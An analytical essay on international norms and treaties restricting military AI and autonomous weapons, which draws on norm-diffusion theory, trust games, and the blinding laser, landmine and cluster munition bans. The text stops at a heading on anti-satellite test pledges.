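# International norms restricting military uses of AI and their acceptance by states that distrust the developers' governments

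## Norms, bans and three kinds of distrust

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, propose targets and steer drones. Some weapons, called autonomous weapon systems, can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Governments have argued for over a decade about which military uses of AI to forbid or limit. Most of the argument concerns autonomous weapon systems, and a smaller part concerns AI that could decide to launch nuclear weapons. In both disputes, states disagree about how much human control to require, meaning how involved a person must be in a decision to use force. One government may accept a system if an operator can call off an attack, while another may insist that a person choose every target.

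The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, which decide by consensus. The most important parties are the United States and China, currently the developer states, meaning those whose companies or laboratories build the most capable AI. Many governments distrust one of them, and some distrust both. A restriction that leaves them out would not cover the most advanced systems, but if they write it, other states may see it as a way for them to keep their lead.

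### What form a restriction can take

People who call for "a ban on killer robots" may mean several different things. The loosest is a norm, a shared standard of what states may and may not do, whether or not it is written into law. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, use the definition common in political science, "a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" excludes the many regular practices that states could drop without anyone condemning them.

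A political commitment is a public pledge by governments that is not legally binding, though a government that breaks one may damage its reputation. A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds only the states that join it. A state usually joins by first signing the treaty, which declares its intention to be bound, and later ratifying it, which makes it binding.

These terms describe how strongly a rule holds. In content, a rule can be a prohibition, which forbids a weapon or a use outright, or a regulation, which allows it under conditions. Either can take any of the forms above, as rules on weapons that select their own targets show.

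| | As a prohibition | As a regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten norm | Armies regard it as disgraceful to let a machine choose whom to attack | Armies expect one another to keep such weapons away from towns |
| Political commitment | Governments announce that they will not field the weapon | Governments pledge to test the weapon and train its operators |
| Treaty | Parties bind themselves in law never to use the weapon | Parties bind themselves to use it only against military equipment such as radars, for a limited time, with an operator who can switch it off |

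A text can exist without much of a norm behind it, and a norm without a text has to be detected some other way. Finnemore and Sikkink look for states justifying their conduct. In the 1990s the United States felt compelled to explain why it still used landmines in South Korea, and they take this as evidence that it recognised an emerging norm against mines, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. They separate a norm's existence from compliance with it, because defining norms by behaviour would make it impossible to ask whether norms change behaviour.

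### How norms spread, and how states stop them

Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's development into three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" with strong views about proper conduct try to win governments over. Finnemore and Sikkink's examples include Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders of the time treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils, so Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that they could spare the wounded and still win.

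In the second stage, the cascade, governments that have adopted the norm use praise, censure and sometimes sanctions to press others to follow. States adopt the norm because they want legitimacy, want to belong, or have leaders who want others to think well of them. In the third stage, internalisation, states conform out of habit. Officers learn the rule in training and nobody debates it any more. Many norms never get past the first stage.

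Finnemore and Sikkink place a tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade, and estimate that it rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Their best-documented case is women's suffrage, which twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, had adopted by 1930. That was more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 opened the campaign in the United States. About forty-eight more states adopted it in the next twenty years. The norm against landmines spread faster. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 that "ratified" the Ottawa treaty that December, though these were signatures.

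A third of the United Nations' 193 members would be 65 states, but reaching that number would not guarantee that a norm tips. The estimate rests on a handful of norms that succeeded, and Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses about tipping tentative and say that nobody has explained why it happens or how to predict it. Autonomous weapons already fit the estimate badly. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), the vast majority of CCW parties agreed that a new binding instrument was urgently needed, yet eight years of meetings had not produced even a voluntary commitment. Human Rights Watch campaigns for such a treaty and may be overstating the majority's support, but a much smaller majority would still exceed a third.

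Part of the explanation may be that calling for a treaty is easier than complying with one. Another part is that some states' support matters more than others'. Finnemore and Sikkink add a second condition, the support of at least some "critical states", those without which the norm's purpose fails. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. The cascade went ahead without the United States, so not every critical state had to join. For a rule on the most advanced military AI, the developer states are critical almost by definition, and because there are only two, the absence of either leaves a very large gap.

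Political scientist Margarita Petrova uses the bans on landmines and cluster munitions to argue that a norm can spread quickly because great powers oppose it, if campaigners and the states leading the effort promote it. The United States, Russia and China opposed both treaties. Whether a similar ban would restrain AI weapons depends on how much it influences states that do not join.

States that dislike a proposed norm also actively resist it. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argues that scholars have studied the promoters of norms and neglected the defenders of the existing order, whom he calls antipreneurs. He argues that when the existing order is well entrenched, antipreneurs have tactical and strategic advantages that scholars have underrated. A state can also take one of two roles between pure promoter and pure defender, which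 he calls the "competitor entrepreneur" and the "creative resister".

Bloomfield says less about how resistance works in practice. *Contesting the heavens* (Bower and Lantis, 2023), a study of American diplomacy on space weapons, sorts the methods into rhetorical, procedural and behavioural ones. A government can deny that the alleged danger exists, pick at the technical details of a draft, or question its sponsors' motives. It can insist that talks stay in a forum that decides by consensus, where every participant effectively has a veto, and oppose moving them to one that votes by majority. It can also build the weapon before the rule arrives, or offer a modest concession that undercuts a more ambitious proposal.

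That last tactic makes voluntary pledges on military AI harder to judge, because the same declaration may be a first step towards law or a substitute for it, and we cannot tell which from its text. Bower and Lantis decline to treat resistance as illegitimate, which seems right, since a government that objects to a draft treaty may be protecting a weapon or may think the draft is a bad one.

Norms can also be harder to spread when their sponsor is unpopular. Finnemore and Sikkink report a hypothesis that norms spread most readily from states that others regard as successful and desirable models. Praise and censure presumably work less well on a government that does not care what whoever is praising or censuring it thinks. Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) describes a route that depends less on the sponsor. He argues that local actors more often rework a foreign idea to fit what they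 already believe and do than let outsiders teach them a norm unchanged, and he objects to accounts in which good global norms overcome bad local beliefs. He calls this reworking localization, a concept he borrows from historians of Southeast Asia, who found that the region's rulers had sought out Indian ideas of authority that strengthened their own rule and discarded whatever did not fit.

His modern evidence comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which faced two imported proposals in the 1990s. The first, "common security", was an idea from Cold War Europe that was renamed "cooperative security" in Asia. ASEAN's members could adapt it to their own way of working, and it led them to formalise their security dialogues and take a central role in a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. The second, "flexible engagement", would have loosened their rule against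 interfering in one another's internal affairs. It largely failed, leaving only some weak policy instruments.

Acharya's argument offers some hope that governments unwilling to adopt a military AI rule from Washington or Beijing might accept a version drafted by their own region. But localization changes the idea. If each region reworks "human control" to suit its armies and existing commitments, states could agree on the phrase while their weapons still operated quite differently. Acharya's two cases also concern dialogue and diplomacy, where regional versions can differ with little harm, but a weapons rule needs them to match more closely.

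### What would count as acceptance

Governments can accept a restriction in ways that commit them to greatly differing degrees. Voting for a General Assembly resolution commits them least, because such resolutions on weapons are recommendations. Signing a declaration commits them somewhat more, and ratifying a treaty more still. States do treat a signature as a commitment. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in Spain in early 2026, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign the joint declaration, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from a Canadian think tank.

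A change of doctrine is less visible but probably more telling. If an army rewrites its manuals, purchasing rules and officer training to require that a person approve each strike, a later government that wants to drop the rule has to undo all of that work. Finnemore and Sikkink would also look for internalisation here, since they regard professional training as one of its main channels.

The strongest evidence that a state accepts a norm is that it follows the norm even at a military disadvantage. A state that has no autonomous weapons shows very little by not using them. Suppose an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator. An army that insists on human control loses the strike, and perhaps the drone, while an army that lets the software finish the attack does not. A commander who accepts that loss to follow the rule provides stronger evidence than any vote.

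These signs can conflict. The United States, Russia, China and India opposed the landmine treaty, but Bloomfield noted in 2015 that the objectors had largely come to conform to it, especially by not selling mines. (This no longer describes Russia, which has been mining Ukraine since 2022.) Whether a state has signed a treaty therefore does not prove whether the norm has influenced it.

### Three kinds of distrust

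Governments that distrust each other may do so for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Distrust of compliance is the belief that another state will secretly break the rule. There are good precedents for this fear. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. The worry is greater with autonomous weapons, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval may differ only in its software from one that does not.

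Distrust of motive is the belief that another state proposes a rule to preserve its own advantage. China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in outer space since the 2000s, and Bower and Lantis find that the United States has seen the proposals as an attempt to constrain its missile defence. China and Russia feared that the United States would revive its Cold War plans to put interceptors in orbit. A state can distrust a rival's motive without suspecting it of cheating, and can even oppose a rule because it believes the rival will keep it.

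Distrust of supply is the belief that a foreign government or company could withhold, alter or monitor the AI a state depends on. Suppose a middle-sized country runs its air defence on a model that an American or Chinese company hosts and updates. In a crisis, the supplier or its government might cut off access, quietly degrade the system or read the data that passes through it. We can't predict from this distrust alone whether the country will welcome international rules that also bind its supplier or refuse any rule that would stop it from building its own replacement.

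### A game of trust

Distrust of compliance is the easiest of the three to quantify. The political scientist Andrew Kydd did so in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), using a series of games in which each state is unsure what kind of state it faces. In a simplified version with illustrative payoffs, two states, A and B, decide at the same time whether to restrain themselves, by keeping some AI weapon out of service, or to arm. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

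| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like joint restraint best, but a state that restrains itself risks doing so alone, for a payoff of 0. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it restrains itself and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* if it arms. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least two thirds.

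Two thirds is a high level of confidence for rivals to have in each other. If each state sees a 60 per cent chance that the other will restrain itself, the expected payoff is 2.4 for restraint and 2.6 for arming. Both therefore arm and get 2, although both would have preferred joint restraint, which is worth 4 to each. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which states that mean each other no harm arm out of fear, and each state's arming confirms the other's fear. Trusting the other side's intentions may not be enough to escape it. State A might be 80 per cent sure that State B prefers joint restraint, but also think that B, nervous about A, would act on that preference only four times in five. A would then see a 64 per cent chance of restraint, just below the threshold. Inspection can help by changing the payoffs as well as the odds. If it gave early warning that raised the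 payoff of restraining alone from 0 to 1, the threshold would drop to one half.

Suppose instead that the payoff from arming alone is 5 and the other payoffs stay the same. The expected payoff from arming is then 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would arm, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Theorists call the first game a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma, and the boundary between them is where arming alone has the same payoff as joint restraint. In the second game, trust cannot make restraint the better choice. Only fear of later punishment, which a single round leaves out, could hold the two states back. Much therefore depends on the military question of whether the side that fields a given AI weapon alone gains a decisive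 advantage or a temporary one.

In practice, states do not know which of these games their rival is playing, but they can sometimes find out by cooperating on a small scale first. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present his model as a two-round game in which the first round is a scaled-down copy of the second. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other player, while a hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Both types get −1 from cooperating alone and 0 from mutual defection. The prior chance that the other player is benign is *t*, and the size of the first round relative to the second is *α*.

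Here *t* is the probability that the other player is benign, and *α* is the stakes of the first round as a share of the second's. A hostile player can expect 2*αt* from defecting at once and *t*(*α* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*α* from feigning goodwill in order to cheat when the stakes are higher, so it has no reason to feign once *α* reaches 2*t*. A benign player can expect *t*(2*α* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*α* from cooperating and *αt* from defecting, so if *t* is below one half it will cooperate as long as *α* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). This limit is always larger than 2*t*, so there is always some size of first step that a benign player will take and a hostile one will not. If *t* is one in five, the first round should carry between 40 and 67 per cent of the stakes of the second. If *t* is one in ten, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 per cent. Reassurance is still possible, but the first step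 has to be smaller and there is much less room to misjudge it.

Kydd's historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose often unilateral moves to disengage the Soviet Union from Europe in the late 1980s eventually reassured even suspicious Western observers. Offensive realists doubt that such steps are generally available, because they think an untrustworthy state could fake any gesture that a trustworthy state could safely make. They conclude that states must assume the worst about one another. In a laboratory experiment by Yoder and Haynes, first rounds of intermediate size worked best, as Kydd's model implies. But players cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and even the most credible signals left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust also did lasting damage, whereas in theory it should only have called for a smaller first step. Foreign ministries, unlike laboratory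 subjects, have intelligence services and long memories, and it is hard to say whether these make trust easier or harder to build. Still, the results count against assuming that a well-chosen gesture between Washington and Beijing would be enough to establish trust.

Distrust of motive fits into this framework only in part. If A suspects that B would rather arm alone, A can express the suspicion as a lower *p*, and gestures that require some sacrifice from B can raise *p*. That suspicion is about what B will do once the rule is in place, whereas the American suspicion of the space proposals was about what the rule would do if everyone kept it. Representing this second suspicion requires changing a payoff that the game takes as given. Suppose that joint restraint would freeze B's lead in some technology, so that it is worth only 2.5 to A. A would then prefer arming alone, which is worth 3.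 Even if inspectors and years of good conduct brought *p* to 1, A would still refuse. A might accept a different rule that also took something from B.

The game also takes the rule as already written, but distrust of motive usually begins with who wrote it. The logic of costly signals does apply to this kind of distrust. A state reveals much more about its intentions by offering to give up a weapon in which it leads than by proposing to ban one it does not need or cannot build, which reveals little. With military AI, however, outsiders can seldom tell what a developer state would be giving up. They may not know how well its systems work or what else it has in development, so a real sacrifice could look the same to them as an empty one.

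## Blinding lasers and landmines: a ban with the great powers and a ban without them

Outsiders can seldom see what a state gives up when it renounces military software, but they could see this more easily with two weapons that governments banned in the 1990s. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people, which hardly any army had fielded. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which many of them had stockpiled for decades, but none of the three great powers signed. Campaigners for a rule on autonomous weapons have drawn on both cases, although the two suggest quite different ways of getting one.

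### The blinding laser protocol

Armed forces took an interest in lasers from the mid-1960s, and about thirty countries eventually explored their military uses. Lasers measure distances, guide bombs and simulate gunfire in training. A more powerful beam can disable a tank by burning out its optical sensors, and it can also blind the crew. According to FAS, an American scientists' organisation that works on weapons policy, looking directly into even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail. Some people considered lasers more acceptable because they thought blinding an enemy was better than killing him.

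The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is a narrow ban. It forbids states to use, or transfer to anyone, any laser weapon whose intended purposes in combat include permanently blinding people, whether they are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. When states use other lasers, they must take feasible precautions against blinding people, such as training their troops.

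The protocol still permits a good deal. An army may use lasers to dazzle people temporarily. It may also fire a laser at a gunsight, even if this blinds the gunner, because the protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect. The main rule does not protect a soldier looking through binoculars, since they enhance vision. A state may also build and store the banned weapons, because the protocol prohibits only their use and transfer.

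Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the cause in 1989 and held four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts over the next two years. It mainly tried to persuade governments in private and did little public campaigning. It argued that blinding causes soldiers unnecessary suffering because the injury is sudden and permanent and no prosthesis can replace an eye. Most other weapons bans are based on harm to civilians.

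The United States resisted a ban on blinding lasers until late in the negotiations. In January 1995 its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. France and Germany wanted to forbid blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device an army used, while the United States and Britain wanted to forbid only weapons designed to blind permanently. The American version prevailed in a closed meeting. The United States, which had adopted a national policy against using such weapons, became one of the ban's leading supporters, though it did not ratify the ban until 2009.

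The usual explanation for this success, that blinding lasers had almost no military value, is largely right, but their value was low partly because of how the negotiators drafted the ban. Lasers in general were very useful, which is why Matheson objected. The negotiators permitted the useful ones and banned only a repellent weapon that no major army needed. If France and Germany had won, the ban would have extended to lasers that armies did need, and one of the great powers might well have blocked it.

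Russia's and China's reasons for agreeing are less clear than those of the United States. In 1989 the Soviet Union had already agreed with the United States to refrain from certain dangerous military activities, including blinding each other's personnel with lasers. China had its own military interest in lasers but did not use its veto under the consensus rule. None of the three had a large stock of the weapon to destroy or a doctrine to rewrite, and none was far enough ahead for the others to suspect that the ban would preserve its lead.

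The protocol does not provide for inspections, and a laser built to destroy sensors may look much like one built to blind people. States could tolerate this because blinding lasers had little military value, so a rival that cheated would gain very little. If states had expected the weapons to give a decisive advantage, the same text would probably have seemed reckless.

### How the landmine campaign left the consensus forum

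An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on, touches or comes near it, and it can remain live for decades after a war. When mines first appeared on nineteenth-century battlefields, many people condemned them as barbarous and cowardly. Armies gradually got used to them, and by the 1980s most officers considered them legal and indispensable for defence.

The political scientist Richard Price, in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), describes how campaigners changed that view. Field hospitals supplied data on the previously unknown number of victims, and photographs showed individual victims. Campaigners also compared mines with chemical and nuclear weapons, which people already considered unusable because they kill indiscriminately. Price calls this grafting, because the new norm draws its strength from an older one. Campaigners also disputed the military case for mines, citing studies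 which found that mines had made little difference to the outcome of wars.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) started in 1992 and soon had more than a thousand member organisations. Some governments acted at about the same time. The United States suspended its mine exports in October 1992, Belgium became the first country to ban mines outright, and France asked for a conference to review the CCW. The conference adopted the laser protocol but agreed only to regulate mines, not ban them. It set different rules for antipersonnel and antitank mines, and for "smart" mines that switch themselves off and "dumb" ones that do not.

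Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, responded in 1996 by inviting governments to negotiate a treaty outside the UN, a process that took fourteen months. The great powers could not veto the text, because only states that had declared their support for a ban could vote and a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute. Everyone else attended as an observer. China, India and Russia did not take part, while the United States joined the talks and tried to weaken the text.

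Parties to the resulting Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years, clear mined land, help victims and report on their progress, and they cannot attach reservations. A party can leave by giving six months' notice, but its withdrawal does not take effect while it is at war. The definition covers only mines that the victim sets off. The treaty permits similar devices that a soldier fires by remote command, so the distinction is in effect a rule about human control.

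Campaigners used the same method against cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. At the CCW's 2006 review conference, only 25 states supported a declaration calling for action. Norway then invited willing governments to negotiate in Oslo, although some organisers feared that too few would come. The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. Its prohibitions and duties are much like those of the Mine Ban Treaty, and it had about 110 parties in 2025.

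The Convention on Cluster Munitions contains an exception that is awkward for opponents of autonomous weapons. It exempts a munition that carries fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it. The drafters treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as an advantage because it would leave fewer unexploded bomblets in fields.

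### What changed among the states that stayed out

The treaty's effect on its members is easy to document. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor, counts 162 parties. Ninety-four countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared their land. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010 respectively. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign and wants the treaty to look worth defending, but it reports the violations in detail.

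Thirty-five states are outside the landmine treaty, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). These states are a harder test of the ban's influence than its members. Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the ban's social power leads even non-parties to comply with much of it.

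Production figures partly support him. More than fifty states once made antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch now reports that 15 states outside the treaty make them or keep the option open, and that only India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. But the total is rising again. A year earlier, ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) listed 12 such states, four of them active.

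On transfers, the United States was long the best evidence for Bower's view. Its export moratorium lasted 32 years, and in June 2022 the Biden administration pledged that, except on the Korean Peninsula, it would not help or encourage anyone to do what the treaty forbids. In November and December 2024 the same administration announced two shipments of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on the weapon in 2025. American restraint was real, but each president could end it. The moratorium began five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though the movement that produced the treaty may have helped to sustain it.

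Few governments still lay antipersonnel mines, but stigma has not stopped those that do. ICBL-CMC has found new use by Myanmar's armed forces every year since its first report in 1999. Iran, North Korea and Russia also laid mines in the latest reporting period. ICBL-CMC lists the United States as a possible user because of evidence that its forces scattered mines from the air over Iran in March 2026, though the evidence concerns antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover.

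Voting for the annual General Assembly resolution in support of the treaty is a less demanding test of acceptance than joining it. In 1997, 142 states voted for the resolution and 18 abstained. In 2024, 173 voted for it, 14 abstained, and only Russia voted against. Six non-parties, including India, Pakistan and South Korea, said that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but had unique security needs. Finnemore and Sikkink look for signs like this that states feel obliged to explain themselves. More than a dozen countries voted for these resolutions before joining the treaty, so a vote has sometimes been a step towards joining.

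Egypt and Iran also said they stayed out because the treaty's sponsors had negotiated it outside the UN. Those sponsors included countries such as Canada and Belgium, which were giving up their own mines and had no lead to protect, so other states should have had little reason to distrust their motives. Some governments still objected to the procedure, or used it as an excuse.

Casualties have not closely tracked which states joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined. The Syrian figure partly reflects people returning home to land that armies had mined years earlier, so it is poor evidence about current use.

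### Withdrawals since 2025

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before December 2025. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They argued that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security environment.

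ICBL-CMC compares these decisions with what the countries' own armed forces had said shortly before. Human Rights Watch and The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) report the production plans.

| State | Notice of withdrawal | Took effect | Earlier view of its armed forces | Reported plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No current need to leave (December 2024) | |
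| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Against leaving (January 2024) | Develop or acquire mines |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | | Develop or acquire mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Mines not a critical capability (2022) | Produce one million from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | | Acquire almost 15 million |

Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, had said that mines did not work well against mechanised infantry, that armies had more efficient weapons, and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie up too many people in peacetime. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026) reports that Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International criticised the Polish government for citing Ukraine's experience without presenting any data that mines had stopped Russian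 troops. Governments may have had secret assessments that supported the use of mines. Finland completed a review in March 2025 but did not publish it.

All five states had voted for the annual resolution and condemned Russia's mines. In October 2024 Finland joined its Nordic neighbours in a statement reaffirming their commitment to the treaty. Less than six months later, its government announced that it would prepare to leave. Such statements are evidently a poor guide to what a government will do when it feels threatened.

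Ukraine could not withdraw because it was at war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation during the conflict, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. In the explanatory note to its draft law, Ukraine argued that it had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had undertaken not to use force against it, and that the invasion was a "fundamental change of circumstances". Under international law, such a change sometimes allows a state to leave a treaty.

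ICBL-CMC replies that the treaty applies in all circumstances, and that Ukraine knew this when it joined. The ban was intended to apply in war. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other parties took a similar view at their meeting in Geneva in December 2025 and rejected the suspension. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that lodged formal objections. Ukraine did not attend the meeting. The National reports that Ukraine has since produced and used mines, including 3D-printed ones and others dropped from drones.

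Ukraine probably has the weaker legal case. But it had no lawful way under the treaty to lay antipersonnel mines against an invader that was laying them on a vast scale, and its government chose to break the rule. A wartime exception would have let Ukraine lay mines without breaching the treaty, but it would also have allowed them during war, when armies lay most of them.

The cluster munition ban has also lost a member, Lithuania, which in March 2025 became the first state to leave it. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, notes new threats of cluster munition procurement and proliferation during 2026.

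### A failing norm or a neighbour outside it

All five states that have left the treaty border Russia, which is not a party. This suggests that a hostile neighbour outside the treaty strongly influences whether a state stays. In a stag hunt, a government that sees its rival arming has no reason to keep restraining itself, and Russia had been laying mines in Ukraine since 2022.

That explanation is incomplete. Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's suspension. Lebanon joined during a conflict, although both its neighbours, Israel and Syria, are outside the treaty. Having a neighbour outside the treaty therefore makes withdrawal more likely but not inevitable. The army assessments are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. If mines were of little use in January 2024, Russia's possession of them did not make them useful by March 2025. The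 governments may have wanted to show resolve, or to avoid being the only side bound by a rule, regardless of how much the rule limited them in practice.

A dispute between Thailand and Cambodia is more worrying for the norm than its small scale suggests, because both countries belong to the treaty. In July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border, after explosions injured Thai soldiers. Cambodia denied it and said the mines were old. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for no more than a few months. Thailand used the treaty's procedure for requesting clarification, and the parties' compliance committee took the matter up with both governments, but the December meeting only noted the two sides' views.

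The withdrawals look more like a serious limit on the norm than its collapse. The states that left did so openly, gave reasons and waited out the notice period, and 162 others remain. But most parties have no hostile neighbour and give up little by banning mines, so their continued membership is weak evidence of the norm's strength. States that expect they might have to fight are a better test, and five of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia have withdrawn.

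### How well the analogies fit AI

Autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers mainly in their military value. A weapon that selects its own targets needs no radio link that an enemy can jam, reacts faster than a human operator and requires fewer personnel. Major armies want these advantages, so they are unlikely to accept a broad ban, even though they accepted the laser protocol. They might accept a narrow ban if negotiators could find a use of AI that is both horrifying and dispensable. Letting a machine decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons may fit that description better than using an armed drone.

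Both earlier campaigns also targeted weapons that people could recognise and that caused distinctive injuries. Mines tear off limbs, and the lasers would have blinded people. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. A missile leaves the same wound whether a person or a program chose the target, and an autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely piloted one. Campaigners have tried to make up for this with the phrase "killer robots", which is memorable but makes the weapons sound like science fiction. For years, governments could also reply that such weapons did not yet exist.

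The landmine campaign's central argument may not transfer either. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that if the objection to autonomous weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from combatants, they become acceptable once they can. AI has improved so quickly that a ban based on its inaccuracy might not last long. Governments already followed this reasoning for simpler devices when they wrote the exemption into the cluster munition treaty. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first, arguing that a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object, however accurate it is.

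The dignity objection would still apply if the technology improved, but it has other problems. An artillery officer who shells a map reference also kills people he has never considered as individuals, and few governments regard artillery as an affront to dignity. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of injured children, whereas those who appeal to dignity must persuade people to condemn the way a decision was made. Strong stigma could also backfire. Many armies already own defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and a campaign that brands all such machines as abhorrent gives those armies a reason to resist it.

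A treaty could avoid the problem of definition by requiring human control over the use of force instead of listing forbidden weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty offers some support for this approach, since it permits a device that a soldier fires and forbids one that its victim sets off. But whether a soldier fired a mine is a yes-or-no question, while human control over AI is harder to judge. An operator may spend a few seconds approving a target that software has selected, and an army could technically comply by using an operator who approves every target.

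The other disagreement is over where to negotiate. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after a single failed attempt, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles over ten years. It attributes part of the delay to the COVID-19 pandemic. One defence of staying is that the campaign had too little support to leave. In 2020 only 30 CCW parties were calling for a ban, Austria was the only EU member among them, and neither Canada nor Norway had taken the lead as they had in the earlier campaigns. The CCW's parties could also, in theory, start deciding by majority vote, since the convention does not strictly require consensus.

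The cluster munition case weakens that defence, because Norway started with the support of only 25 states and had a treaty within two years. Wide support may be as much a result of a government's decision to lead as a condition for it. Majority voting would be hard to introduce in the CCW because the states that benefit from the veto would resist losing it. Negotiating outside the CCW, as some governments now propose, avoids that obstacle but makes it easier for the great powers to stay away.

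How much the great powers' absence would weaken a ban depends on the weapon. Dozens of countries made landmines and many more bought them, so a treaty among small and middle-sized states could shut down much of the trade by itself. A similar treaty might restrain the many countries that can build or buy simple autonomous drones. It would do less to limit the most advanced military AI, because the United States and China develop it for their own forces and do not need foreign buyers. The American landmine shipments to Ukraine show that a supplier outside the treaty can also undermine it by offering a member the banned weapon when that member is most tempted to accept.

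The pressure to leave a treaty restricting autonomous weapons would probably be stronger than it was with mines. Estonia and Latvia left the Mine Ban Treaty although their commanders had recently said they could manage without mines. A commander whose drones were losing their radio links to enemy jamming would be unlikely to say the same about autonomy.

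## Anti-satellite tests and cyber operations: rules proposed by one rival and rules drafted by several

Negotiators could define a landmine or a blinding laser by what it was built to do. That is harder with a missile that can hit either an incoming warhead or a satellite, and harder still with computer code that can either spy on a power grid or switch it off. Governments have therefore written rules on how states use these technologies instead of banning them, and a rule on military AI would probably also have to govern use. In 2022 the United States alone drafted a pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests, then asked other countries to make the same pledge. Experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, jointly drafted the UN's eleven norms on cyber operations and agreed on them in 2015.

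### What the American pledge covers

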